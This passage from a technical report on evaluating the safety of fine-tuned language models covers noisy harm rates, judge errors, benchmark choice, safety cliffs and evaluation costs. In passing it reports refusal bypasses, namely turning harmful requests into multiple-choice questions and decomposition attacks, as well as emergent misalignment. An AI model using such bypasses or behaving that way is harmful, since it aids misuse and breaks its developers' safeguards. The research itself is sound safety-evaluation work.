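| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Even at temperature 0, a model's responses to the same prompt can vary, because graphics processors can round sums differently from one batch to the next, which sometimes changes the most probable word. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts at temperature 0, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels for nine of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made it less consistent.

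A flip rate of 20% makes the harm rate uncertain by much less than 20 points, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel. If a fifth of the 876 prompts were coin tosses between refusing and complying, and the rest always got the same result, the harm rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points.

Flips matter more for individual prompts. Larsen found that Llama's label from a single response matched the majority label from five for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. He recommends at least three responses per prompt when temperatures are mixed. That advice suits someone who wants to classify each prompt correctly. A developer estimating a harm rate should average the labels instead, because a majority vote would count a prompt as safe even if it drew a harmful answer one time in five.

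Users can also repeat a request that a model has refused. Across the four models, Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model (13% of the total) in which at least one of 20 responses complied. For half of these, a user would expect to need at most two attempts. A developer who worries about persistent users could limit the chance of at least one harmful response in, say, five attempts. That chance will be higher than the ordinary harm rate, so she should state which of the two her limit applies to.

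### The same recipe with a different training seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how far a safety score depends on choices that ought not to matter. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five training seeds, using LoRA for five passes through the data and saving a checkpoint after each pass, which produced 100 checkpoints. Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions produced another 50, for a total of 150.

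The checkpoints responded to the 440 harmful prompts in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, ten in each of 44 categories. SORRY-Bench's own judge, a Mistral model fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled responses, decided whether each response fulfilled the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled.

Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

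With 440 prompts and a score near 0.78, the binomial standard error is 2.0 points, so the nine-point range is about four and a half standard errors wide. If the five scores were independent draws with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, their range would average 4.6 points and would reach nine in about one set in 80. Fraser and colleagues had 40 such sets of five (two models, two datasets, five checkpoints and two temperatures) and picked out the widest, so the range is unusual but not astonishing by this calculation. But the calculation overstates how much chance could contribute, because all five models answered the same 440 prompts, and luck in the choice of prompts cannot explain a difference between them. At least part of the range therefore probably reflects real differences between the models.

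The seed may not account for all of the spread in scores. Fraser and colleagues measured every model at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and they report the extreme case while discussing 0.7, where random decoding adds to the spread. They also tested single models five times each at 0.7 and found that the fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the starting models'.

A developer who tests only one seed can easily draw the wrong conclusion about a setting such as temperature. Averaged over five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single seed might have shown the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference with Mistral.

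Seed variation matters differently to someone choosing a model than to someone studying a method. A developer releases one set of weights. Another seed might have given a safer model, but that doesn't make her measurement of this one wrong. She can even treat the five seeds as five candidates and keep the best. The variation does become a source of error when she draws conclusions about a recipe, such as a learning rate or a data mix, or expects the same harm rate when she trains again. The table of fifteen data mixes has one result for each mix, so it is better evidence about those fifteen models than about the mixes.

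Training every recipe five times takes a lot of compute, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests a shortcut. It compares ten models with one billion weights, trained with different starting weights and data orders, on general benchmarks. Benchmarks with more variation between these models' scores also tended to have more variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer could therefore estimate the noise from checkpoints she already has. It is unclear whether this works for safety scores in fine-tuning, because those scores can drift steadily as training continues. The variation between checkpoints would then include drift as well as noise.

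### When the judge is wrong

Three of the same researchers returned to the problem a year later. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the conclusions hold when the judge or benchmark changes. The researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five datasets: general instructions, school mathematics, science reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and yes/no reading questions. Using four LoRA settings and five passes through the data, they produced 400 checkpoints, which they tested on 1,840 safety questions from four collections.

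The study used two judges: the SORRY-Bench judge, which detects compliance, and Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that detects harmful content. The table gives the harm rate according to Llama Guard for the two Qwen models, using the most accurate checkpoint for each task.

| Fine-tuned on | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 8.5% | 7.0% |
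| Science reasoning | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses of models trained on harmless multiple-choice science questions and found that the models had learned to answer everything with a single letter, including questions about crimes. Llama Guard had labelled many of these letters unsafe, which made both models appear dangerous. It also labelled a reply of "FALSE" unsafe when a Llama model trained on yes/no questions gave it to a request for help with destroying evidence of a murder. A developer with a 10% harm limit would have rejected the multiple-choice models for the wrong reason. They had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which a harm rate does not measure.

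Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, and it is high for gibberish. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the model's task. This is sensible because even a single letter can be a harmful answer to a multiple-choice question, and they cite work in which researchers bypassed refusals by turning harmful requests into such questions.

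Even when responses are fluent, compliance is not the same as harm. Fraser and colleagues describe a user who asks for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and the judge recorded the request as fulfilled. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the models trained on general instructions generally had higher compliance rates than harm rates, and that the two rates often moved in opposite directions for the smallest Llama model. Between the first and fifth pass, that model's harm rate fell while its compliance rate rose overall. A developer choosing among those five checkpoints could favour the last for its lower harm rate or the first for its lower compliance rate.

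The choice of measure may also explain part of an apparent contradiction. Fraser and colleagues, who counted compliance, found that more passes through the data left harmfulness the same or made it worse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who mainly counted harm, found that it generally rose over the first two passes and then fell. Both groups tested the smallest Llama model and found that its compliance rose. The studies also differ in other ways, including a tenfold difference in learning rate, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the only cause.

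A third way to judge responses is to search them for refusal phrases. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed list of such phrases with Llama Guard. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they contained no listed phrase. A developer who counts every response without a refusal phrase as harmful will therefore tend to overstate the harm rate.

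Two judges can disagree even when they have the same instructions. Larsen took responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that Claude 3.5 Haiku had labelled and gave them to a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with the same three labels. The judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses, but most of those were plain refusals, which are easy to label. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled as compliance, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same label to fewer than half. The harm rate for the same responses therefore depends on which model judges them and on what counts as harmful.

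| What counts as harmful | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance only | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Compliance or partial help | 13.0% | 19.6% |

The lowest figure would pass a 6% limit, and the highest is more than three times that limit. This data has 20 responses per prompt, so the variation from random decoding has mostly averaged out, and collecting more responses would not make the four figures agree.

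Automated scanners have the same weakness. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that attacks a model and reports how often each type of attack succeeds. They kept about 23,000 prompts and responses fixed and replaced Garak's standard judges, which mostly look for set words and patterns, with a language model. The two methods gave different verdicts on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in a category called Misleading. The reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction.

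Erez and colleagues then checked the labels with another language model, GPT-5.2. According to this check, using better judges for the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. These figures depend on GPT-5.2's own accuracy, although a comparison with human labels supported its reliability.

A comparison between two models is more reliable than an absolute score only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both. Chu and colleagues provide a small test of this. They mixed 100 responses from their original and edited models, hid which model wrote each one, and had a person, Llama Guard and Claude label them.

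| Judge | Safety rate, original models | Safety rate, edited models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| Llama Guard | 63% | 78% | 15 points |
| Claude | 70% | 96% | 26 points |

All three judges rated the edited models safer than the originals. But Llama Guard's safety rate was five points below the person's for the original models and 16 points below for the edited ones, so its errors did not cancel out in the comparison. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one person rating 100 responses. Still, using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a new model may produce a kind of response that the judge handles badly.

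### When the benchmark changes the verdict

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared their four collections of questions while keeping Llama Guard as the judge. In their clearest example, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on school mathematics had a harm rate well below the starting model's on SORRY-Bench but above the starting model's on a collection they call BeaverTails-Intent. A developer with the rule "no worse than the starting model" would have accepted the fine-tuned model based on SORRY-Bench and rejected it based on BeaverTails-Intent.

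The collections were built in different ways. SORRY-Bench spreads its prompts evenly over 44 kinds of harm, some as mild as unqualified financial advice. For BeaverTails-Intent, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort prompts by the user's intention and kept 500 that it classified as harmful. When they checked 100 of its classifications by hand, they agreed with 78. So a classifier's errors can affect which prompts a benchmark includes, before the model has answered any of them.

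Combining several benchmarks improves coverage, but the combined score depends on how many prompts each one contributes. Of the 1,840 questions, 1,200 come from the two BeaverTails collections, so the total mostly reflects those. The mix of topics can matter just as much. In Larsen's prompts, 112 of 876 asked for copyrighted text, and the compliance rate on these was 45.9%, which alone adds almost six points to the average. A developer who regards song lyrics as a minor problem could remove these prompts and sharply lower her harm rate without changing the model. Separate limits for separate kinds of harm would be better, though each would rest on fewer prompts and have a larger standard error.

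A benchmark can also change during a study. Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on versions of GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the prompts ask for political persuasion, so they finished the study with the other 430 prompts. Dropping the ten prompts can shift an average score by at most about 2.3 points, but that is more than the standard error of most scores in the study.

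No published benchmark is a random sample of what a particular developer's users will ask. The standard error estimates the typical gap between a model's score on the benchmark's prompts and its score on an unlimited number of similar prompts. A chatbot for hospital patients will get different questions, and the standard error doesn't measure how much the model's score would change on those.

### What more testing can reduce

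| Source of error | What reduces it | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | More prompts from the same pool | More responses to the same prompts |
| Random decoding | More responses, or more prompts | More labels for the same responses |
| Training seed, when judging a recipe | More training runs | More prompts or responses for one model |
| Inconsistent labels from the judge | Repeated labels, or more responses | More training runs with one judge's label for each model |
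| Consistent mistakes by the judge | Human labels, or a better judge | More prompts, responses or training runs |
| Kinds of harm missing from the benchmark | Other benchmarks, or prompts from real use | More prompts of the same kinds |

A consistent error by the judge can do the most damage when the limit is low. Let h be the true harm rate, f the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful ones that it misses. The measured rate will on average be:

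measured rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

Suppose a candidate has a true harm rate of 1%, and the judge misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 2.9%, so the candidate fails a 2% limit that it actually meets. With 500 prompts the standard error is 0.75 points, and the developer might suspect that the result was due to chance. Increasing the number of prompts to 50,000 reduces the standard error to 0.07 points but leaves the judge's errors in place, so she would be very confident in rejecting a model that meets the limit.

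She would do better to keep the 500 prompts and read the 14 or so responses that the judge flagged, which would remove the false alarms. Finding the harmful responses that the judge missed would take longer, because they are scattered among the other 486.

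## Why can a small change in training cause a large change in a safety score?

A developer cannot train a model at every possible setting. She tries a few learning rates or data mixes and uses the results to guess what the untested ones would do. This works if the scores are smooth, meaning that nearby settings give similar scores. In symbols, smoothness caps how fast the harm rate can change:

|harm(x) − harm(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

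Here x and x′ are two settings, d is the distance between them, and L is the most the harm rate can change per unit of distance. Suppose that doubling the learning rate counts as a distance of 1. If L is 0.5 percentage points and a model has a harm rate of 1%, doubling its learning rate gives a harm rate of at most 1.5%, which is within a 2% limit. If L is 20 points, the upper bound is 21%, which is too high to show whether the model would stay within the limit.

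### Three explanations for a jump

Suppose the measured harm rate is 2% at one learning rate and 16% at the next. This jump has at least three possible explanations.

Random error is one possible cause. With 500 prompts, the standard errors of the two scores are about 0.6 and 1.6 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain a gap of 14 points. An unlucky training seed might explain part of it, which the developer can check by training again at both settings with new seeds.

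Another possible cause is a sharp change in behaviour. Somewhere between the two learning rates, the model may have stopped refusing requests, or started behaving in a new way, such as answering everything with a single letter. Training a few models at learning rates in between would show where this happens.

The jump can also come from the metric. A harm rate counts each response as harmful or not. If a model becomes slightly less inclined to refuse, the rate doesn't change until the responses to some prompts switch from harmless to harmful, and many may switch at once. To detect the gradual change, the developer needs a graded measure, such as the probability the model assigns to a refusal.

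### How a gradual change becomes a jump

A toy model shows how the metric can do this. Give each harmful prompt a refusal margin, a number for how strongly the model leans towards refusing it. The model complies when the margin is below zero. Across prompts, the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 0.5. The compliance rate is then

Φ(−μ / 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table lowers the mean margin in equal steps.

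| Mean margin | Compliance rate | Expected count in 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.003% | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.13% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 79 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 250 |

A drop in the margin from 2.0 to 1.5 is very hard to detect, because a test with 500 prompts will usually find at most one harmful response at either margin. A drop from 0.5 to 0 raises the harm rate by 34 percentage points. A developer watching only the harm rate would think that the model had stayed the same for a while and then suddenly broken.

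The compliance rate rises more steeply as the mean margin falls when the prompts are more alike. If the margins have a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, lowering the mean from 0.2 to −0.2 raises the compliance rate from 2.3% to 97.7%. A benchmark of similar requests can therefore show a sharper jump in compliance than a more varied one.

A jump of this kind affects users as much as any other, because at a compliance rate of 16%, about one harmful request in six succeeds. But the developer can anticipate the jump by tracking the margin as well as the rate.

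### The safety basin

The idea of a safety cliff became well known through experiments on models now several generations old. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four chat models in random directions. The models had 7 to 8 billion weights each and included Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each shift was scaled to its layer, so a distance of 0.5 meant a change half as large as the layer's own weights. They divided each direction into 20 steps and tested the model at each step on 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard benchmark. They counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

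All four models kept refusing harmful requests while their weights stayed near the original values, in a region the researchers named the safety basin. Further out, the refusals disappeared so abruptly that the researchers compared the change to a step function. By contrast, scores on exam questions in mathematics, history and policy were highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

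Counting refusal phrases could have produced a misleading sudden drop in the safety score, because a broken model that writes gibberish doesn't refuse either. But Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently when the attacks succeeded, and that the basin also appeared with other judges and datasets. With only 20 steps per direction, a vertical drop looks the same as a steep slope between two neighbouring points. The metric probably also contributed, but exam answers are marked right or wrong too, and those scores fell gradually. The metric therefore can't be the whole explanation unless the margins on harmful prompts are much more alike than those on exam questions.

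All four models had low harm rates before the shifts, between 0.2% and 2.5% on the full set of 520 prompts, but their basins differed in width and depth. You therefore can't tell from a low harm rate how close a model is to the edge of its basin. Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE, which averages safety over the surrounding region. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of the prompts and Vicuna with 89.2%. The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, as predicted, but this is weak evidence for the score because there were only two models and both lost nearly all their safety.

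Later work found similar basins in newer models. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B keeps a safety score of at least 90% on AdvBench, averaged over many random draws of noise, when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.003. The basin's width also depends on the direction in which the weights move. *AsFT* (2025) draws a line in weight space from an unaligned model to its aligned version. Shifts along that line preserved safety, while shifts at right angles to it quickly destroyed it.

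*AsFT* also formally defines the basin as the set of shifts within a given range that keep the attack success rate below a threshold. This threshold works like a developer's limit, so tightening the limit from 10% to 2% shrinks the basin.

### Why fine-tuning heads for the edge

Random shifts may be a poor guide to fine-tuning, which doesn't move the weights at random. If safety depends on d of the n directions in which the weights can move, a random shift puts on average only d/n of its squared length into those d directions. With 100 such directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 80 million. If fine-tuning acted like a random shift, training on harmless data should hardly affect safety, but it often does.

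Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that training starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. Under their conditions, the curvature of the loss surface then bends the path towards those directions. Early in training, the displacement into them grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of the displacement, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴.

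If the damage were exactly proportional to t⁴, doubling the training time t would multiply the damage by 16, and a tenth of the way through a run the damage would be only a ten-thousandth of its final value. A plot would look flat and then rise steeply, although the curve is smooth. A yes-or-no metric would make the rise look even steeper.

The proof assumes an idealised starting model that already behaves exactly as its developers want, although Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough. It measures damage by the probabilities of good responses, not by a harm rate. The proof makes late, rapid failure plausible, but developers can't use it to predict the step at which a training run will cross a limit.

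### Learning rate, batch size and number of steps

Springer and colleagues treat the fragility of safety as intrinsic to fine-tuning, but Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of it to badly chosen settings. They fine-tuned chat models on general instruction data and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. With Llama 2 7B and the Dolly dataset, better settings cut unsafe responses on AdvBench from 83 of 520 (16.0%) to 24 (4.6%). With the Alpaca dataset, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%.

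The table compares ordinary and tuned settings for three models fine-tuned on Dolly. The last two columns give scores on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, where higher is better.

| Model | Unsafe, ordinary settings | Unsafe, tuned settings | Harmless prompts, ordinary | Harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
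| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

Kim and colleagues say that tuning maintained usefulness. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction following scored out of 10, Llama 2 rose from 4.46 to 4.89 with Dolly but fell from 4.98 to 4.67 with Alpaca. All three models also did worse on the harmless prompts, so some of the gain in safety may have come from refusing more often. If a developer also limits over-refusal, the tuned settings could bring a candidate within the safety limit but push it past the over-refusal limit.

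The two positions can be reconciled, because good settings appear to slow the loss of safety without preventing it. Tuning the settings removed most of the damage to Llama 2, but the model still gave 24 unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues counted only one from the original model on the same benchmark, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

The effect of a setting also depends on the data. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from a third dataset, ORCA, they found no unsafe responses. With 50,000 examples, 0.19% of responses were unsafe. A developer who changes her dataset can't assume that the safety score will still change sharply at the same setting.

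Even a minor technical choice in training can more than quadruple a model's unsafe rate. Kim and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point. The unsafe rate was 2.7% when they updated the average after every step, 12.1% when they updated it every five steps, and 12.7% when they updated it every ten.

The harm rate does not always move in one direction as a training setting increases. Kim and colleagues found that larger batches were safer, but *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which used just 100 selected training examples, found that harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. A developer would conclude that larger batches are more dangerous after testing only sizes below the peak, or that they are safer after testing only sizes above it. In the same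 experiments, harmfulness rose with learning rates above 0.00005 and then levelled off.

Training settings also affect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In a LessWrong post on how the choice of optimiser affects it, Jason, a researcher on the Astra Fellowship, writes that misalignment rates vary several-fold across models trained on the same data, and that modest changes to the learning rate or the scaling of a LoRA adapter can more than double them. Much of the effect seems to come from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, which is a reason to test earlier checkpoints. These results are evidence that misalignment is sensitive to settings, but not that it begins abruptly, since a rate can double between two settings without a sudden jump.

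### A 10% change in a merge

Merging makes it unusually easy to see how smoothly a model's scores change, because a developer can change the merging weight and leave everything else alone. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended each of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its version from before instruction and safety training. A weight of 0 gives the earlier version and a weight of 1 gives the finished chat model.

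They measured toxic language with ToxiGen, where higher scores are safer, and hazardous knowledge with WMDP, where lower scores are safer. The table also includes Gemma's score for following instructions.

| Merging weight | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, instructions | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
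| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.9 reduced Gemma's score by less than a point on instructions but by 28 points on ToxiGen. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, rose from 39.8% to 41.4%. A developer who looked only at helpfulness would probably have been pleased with this merge.

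The WMDP scores stayed within about four points for each model. WMDP measures a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, and a model with extensive knowledge can still refuse to share it, so the stable scores aren't evidence that the merges were safe.

The ToxiGen jump is too large to be sampling noise on any test of reasonable size, but the metric may have exaggerated it. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Identical scores from four different models suggest a floor, which a model might reach by giving the same answer to nearly every item. A floor would hide any gradual change beneath it. There were also no merges between 0.9 and 1.0, so the score could have dropped steeply but gradually over that range rather than all at once.

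Helpfulness can also fall sharply. A merging weight above 1 exaggerates the effect of the later training. When the researchers raised the weight from 1.1 to 2.0, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 10.3% on instructions and from 55.1% to 0.6% on hard mathematics problems.

### Changes in the data and during the run

Changing the data mix can also cause a jump in the safety score. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 harmless examples. Some were ordinary, and others were examples that the original model tended to refuse, paired with their normal helpful answers. They varied the share of the second kind and tested each model on harmful prompts after 1,000 training steps. They counted responses without a refusal phrase, and a language model also rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. The last column gives the mean margin that would produce each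 non-refusal rate under the toy model.

| Share of examples the model tended to refuse | Non-refusal rate | Mean harm rating | Implied mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 | −0.29 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 | −0.78 |

The implied margin falls by 0.26 between shares of 50% and 70% and by 0.55 between 70% and 90%. It would fall at a steady pace if the metric alone were responsible for the jump, so on this reading the model's behaviour also changed faster at high shares, and the metric magnified the change. The harm ratings rose by only about a quarter of their possible range while the non-refusal rate rose from 15% to 94%, so many of the responses that weren't refusals were evidently not very harmful.

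These results matter for reducing over-refusal, because developers usually do this by training on harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. In the example with fifteen data mixes, adding such requests caused few extra unsafe responses, but that training set also contained many safety examples. Testing the model on ordinary requests may not reveal a loss of safety. When Wang and colleagues trained a larger Llama model entirely on wrongly refused harmless requests, its refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests went from 3.0% to 3.5%, while its non-refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 1% to 94%.

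Safety also rose and fell during training. With a low share of these examples, the changes were small or unstable. With intermediate shares, the harm measures spiked and then partly recovered, and with high shares the damage lasted. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore fall on opposite sides of a limit. The later one may be safer, so a developer who stops testing at the first failure could miss it.

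In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added ordinary mathematics problems to 1,000 of these examples. The non-refusal rate was 95% with 1,500 problems and 56% with 2,000. Even on a test of 100 prompts, the standard error of each rate is at most five points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. But each mix was trained only once, so either the extra 500 problems or the random seed could have caused the drop.

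### Searching near a cliff

Interpolation, which estimates an untested candidate's score from those of tested candidates on either side, can be very inaccurate where scores change sharply. Suppose a developer had tested Gemma only at merging weights of 0.5 and 1.0. A straight line between the two ToxiGen scores would give 77.8 at a weight of 0.9, almost 20 points above the measured 58.2.

Extrapolation is even riskier. A straight line through the first three non-refusal rates in the data-mix table predicts about 20% at a share of 90%, but the measured rate was 72%. A surrogate that assumes smooth scores can produce the same error. Two sensible precautions are testing extra candidates where the scores change fastest and testing the exact candidate that the developer means to release.

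Choosing a candidate well inside the feasible region also helps. Suppose two candidates in the toy model have true harm rates of 0.13% and 1.9%, so both meet a 2% limit. If a later change lowers the mean margin of each by 0.3, their harm rates rise to 0.8% and 7%.

Developers often make small changes to a model, such as editing the system prompt, rounding the weights to save memory, or repeating the training with fresh data. When Peng and colleagues removed the default system prompt from an early Mistral model, its VISAGE safety score fell from 74 to 21.

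The harm rate alone can't always show which candidate is safer, because two models may both give no harmful responses to 500 prompts even though one is much closer to giving them. The developer can compare the probabilities the models assign to refusing, or check whether the checkpoints just before and after each candidate, and models trained with slightly different learning rates, also meet the limits. If they do, the candidate is less likely to be near a point where a small change in training would make it fail.

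She can also shift the weights in random directions and repeat the test, as Peng and colleagues did. They found that three directions gave a stable average. With 20 steps in each direction and 80 prompts per step, that takes 4,800 responses for each candidate. But the results in *AsFT* suggest that random directions can miss the ones that affect safety most.

Keeping a model well below the harm limit can push it closer to the over-refusal limit, so a candidate needs some distance from both. Sometimes no such candidate is available, as when only one of the fifteen mixes was feasible, and a developer who wants a buffer has to train more candidates.

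## What does it cost to evaluate one candidate, and how can the cost be cut?

A developer who trains more candidates must also test them. For one measure, such as the harm rate, the cost is

cost = R × N × K × T × (g + j)

Here N is the number of prompts, K the number of responses per prompt, and T the number of test conditions, such as temperatures or system prompts. Generating a response costs g and judging it costs j. R is the number of training seeds, which is 1 when a developer is judging a single candidate and higher when she is judging a training recipe. Harm and over-refusal need different prompts, so she calculates the two costs separately and adds them.

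For estimating a harm rate, K can usually stay at 1, because adding new prompts reduces the error more than repeating the same ones. A developer who wants to know how often each prompt succeeds needs a much larger K. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that these per-prompt estimates settle after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

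Testing under many conditions can be expensive. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,400 prompts with four attack techniques at two temperatures, for 11,200 responses per model. A single-turn attack takes one call to a model, two other techniques take three and four, and decomposition, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, takes six. Testing each model therefore took 39,200 calls.

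All of this has to be repeated for each candidate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had 400 checkpoints and 1,840 safety questions, which makes 736,000 responses to judge, not counting any tests of accuracy.

### What 736,000 judgements cost

The table shows the estimated cost of judging that many responses once, based on the prices and speeds that Jeon and colleagues list. Each judgement by a commercial model is assumed to take 800 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 20 of output. Human judges are assumed to take one minute per response and cost $30 an hour.

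| Judge | Price or speed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | 245 responses a second at $22.03 an hour | $18 | 50 minutes |
| Ettin-400M | 101 a second at $22.03 an hour | $44 | 2 hours |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 / $0.60 per million tokens in / out | $97 | depends on the service |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $662 | depends on the service |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 / $15 | $1,987 | depends on the service |
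| Llama Guard 4 | 1.31 a second at $22.03 an hour | $3,440 | 6.5 days |
| A person | one a minute at $30 an hour | $368,000 | about six working years |

Llama Guard 4 would probably run much faster on a better set-up than it did here. Jeon and colleagues ran it on old V100 graphics processors, and its speed hardly changed when they sent it 64 responses at a time instead of one.

Generating short answers is cheap. Generating 736,000 responses of 300 tokens each to 50-token prompts would cost about $220 at the price Jeon and colleagues list for Llama 4 Maverick. A developer running her own fine-tuned model pays for processor time instead, so her cost will differ.

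At these prices, testing 64 candidates on 1,000 short prompts each costs about $77 in total with Claude Haiku as the judge, so few developers need elaborate statistics to reduce the cost. The savings matter when people do the judging, when the search covers thousands of candidates, or when the model carries out long tasks. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that a single task in some benchmarks for AI agents costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. He also gives the example of a suite with 200 tasks, 1,000 items per task and five repetitions, which takes a million calls for one model.

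### Cheaper judges

The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases, which costs almost nothing to use but tends to overstate harm. Jeon and colleagues tested prefix matching, a version that checks for the phrases only at the start of a response.

A small encoder is the next step up. An encoder reads the whole text in one pass and outputs a label, whereas a decoder, the usual kind of chat model, writes its verdict token by token. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M, which have 150 million and 400 million weights, and compared them with decoder judges on 42,899 responses. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful according to the reference labels, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.

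| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 79% | 5.1% |
| SORRY-Bench instructions, GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 89% | 7.3% |
| Ettin-150M | 52% | 58% | 4.8% |
| Ettin-400M | 30% | 85% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44% | 34% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general safety prompt | 19% | 99% | 25.1% |
| Prefix matching | 6% | 96% | 74.9% |

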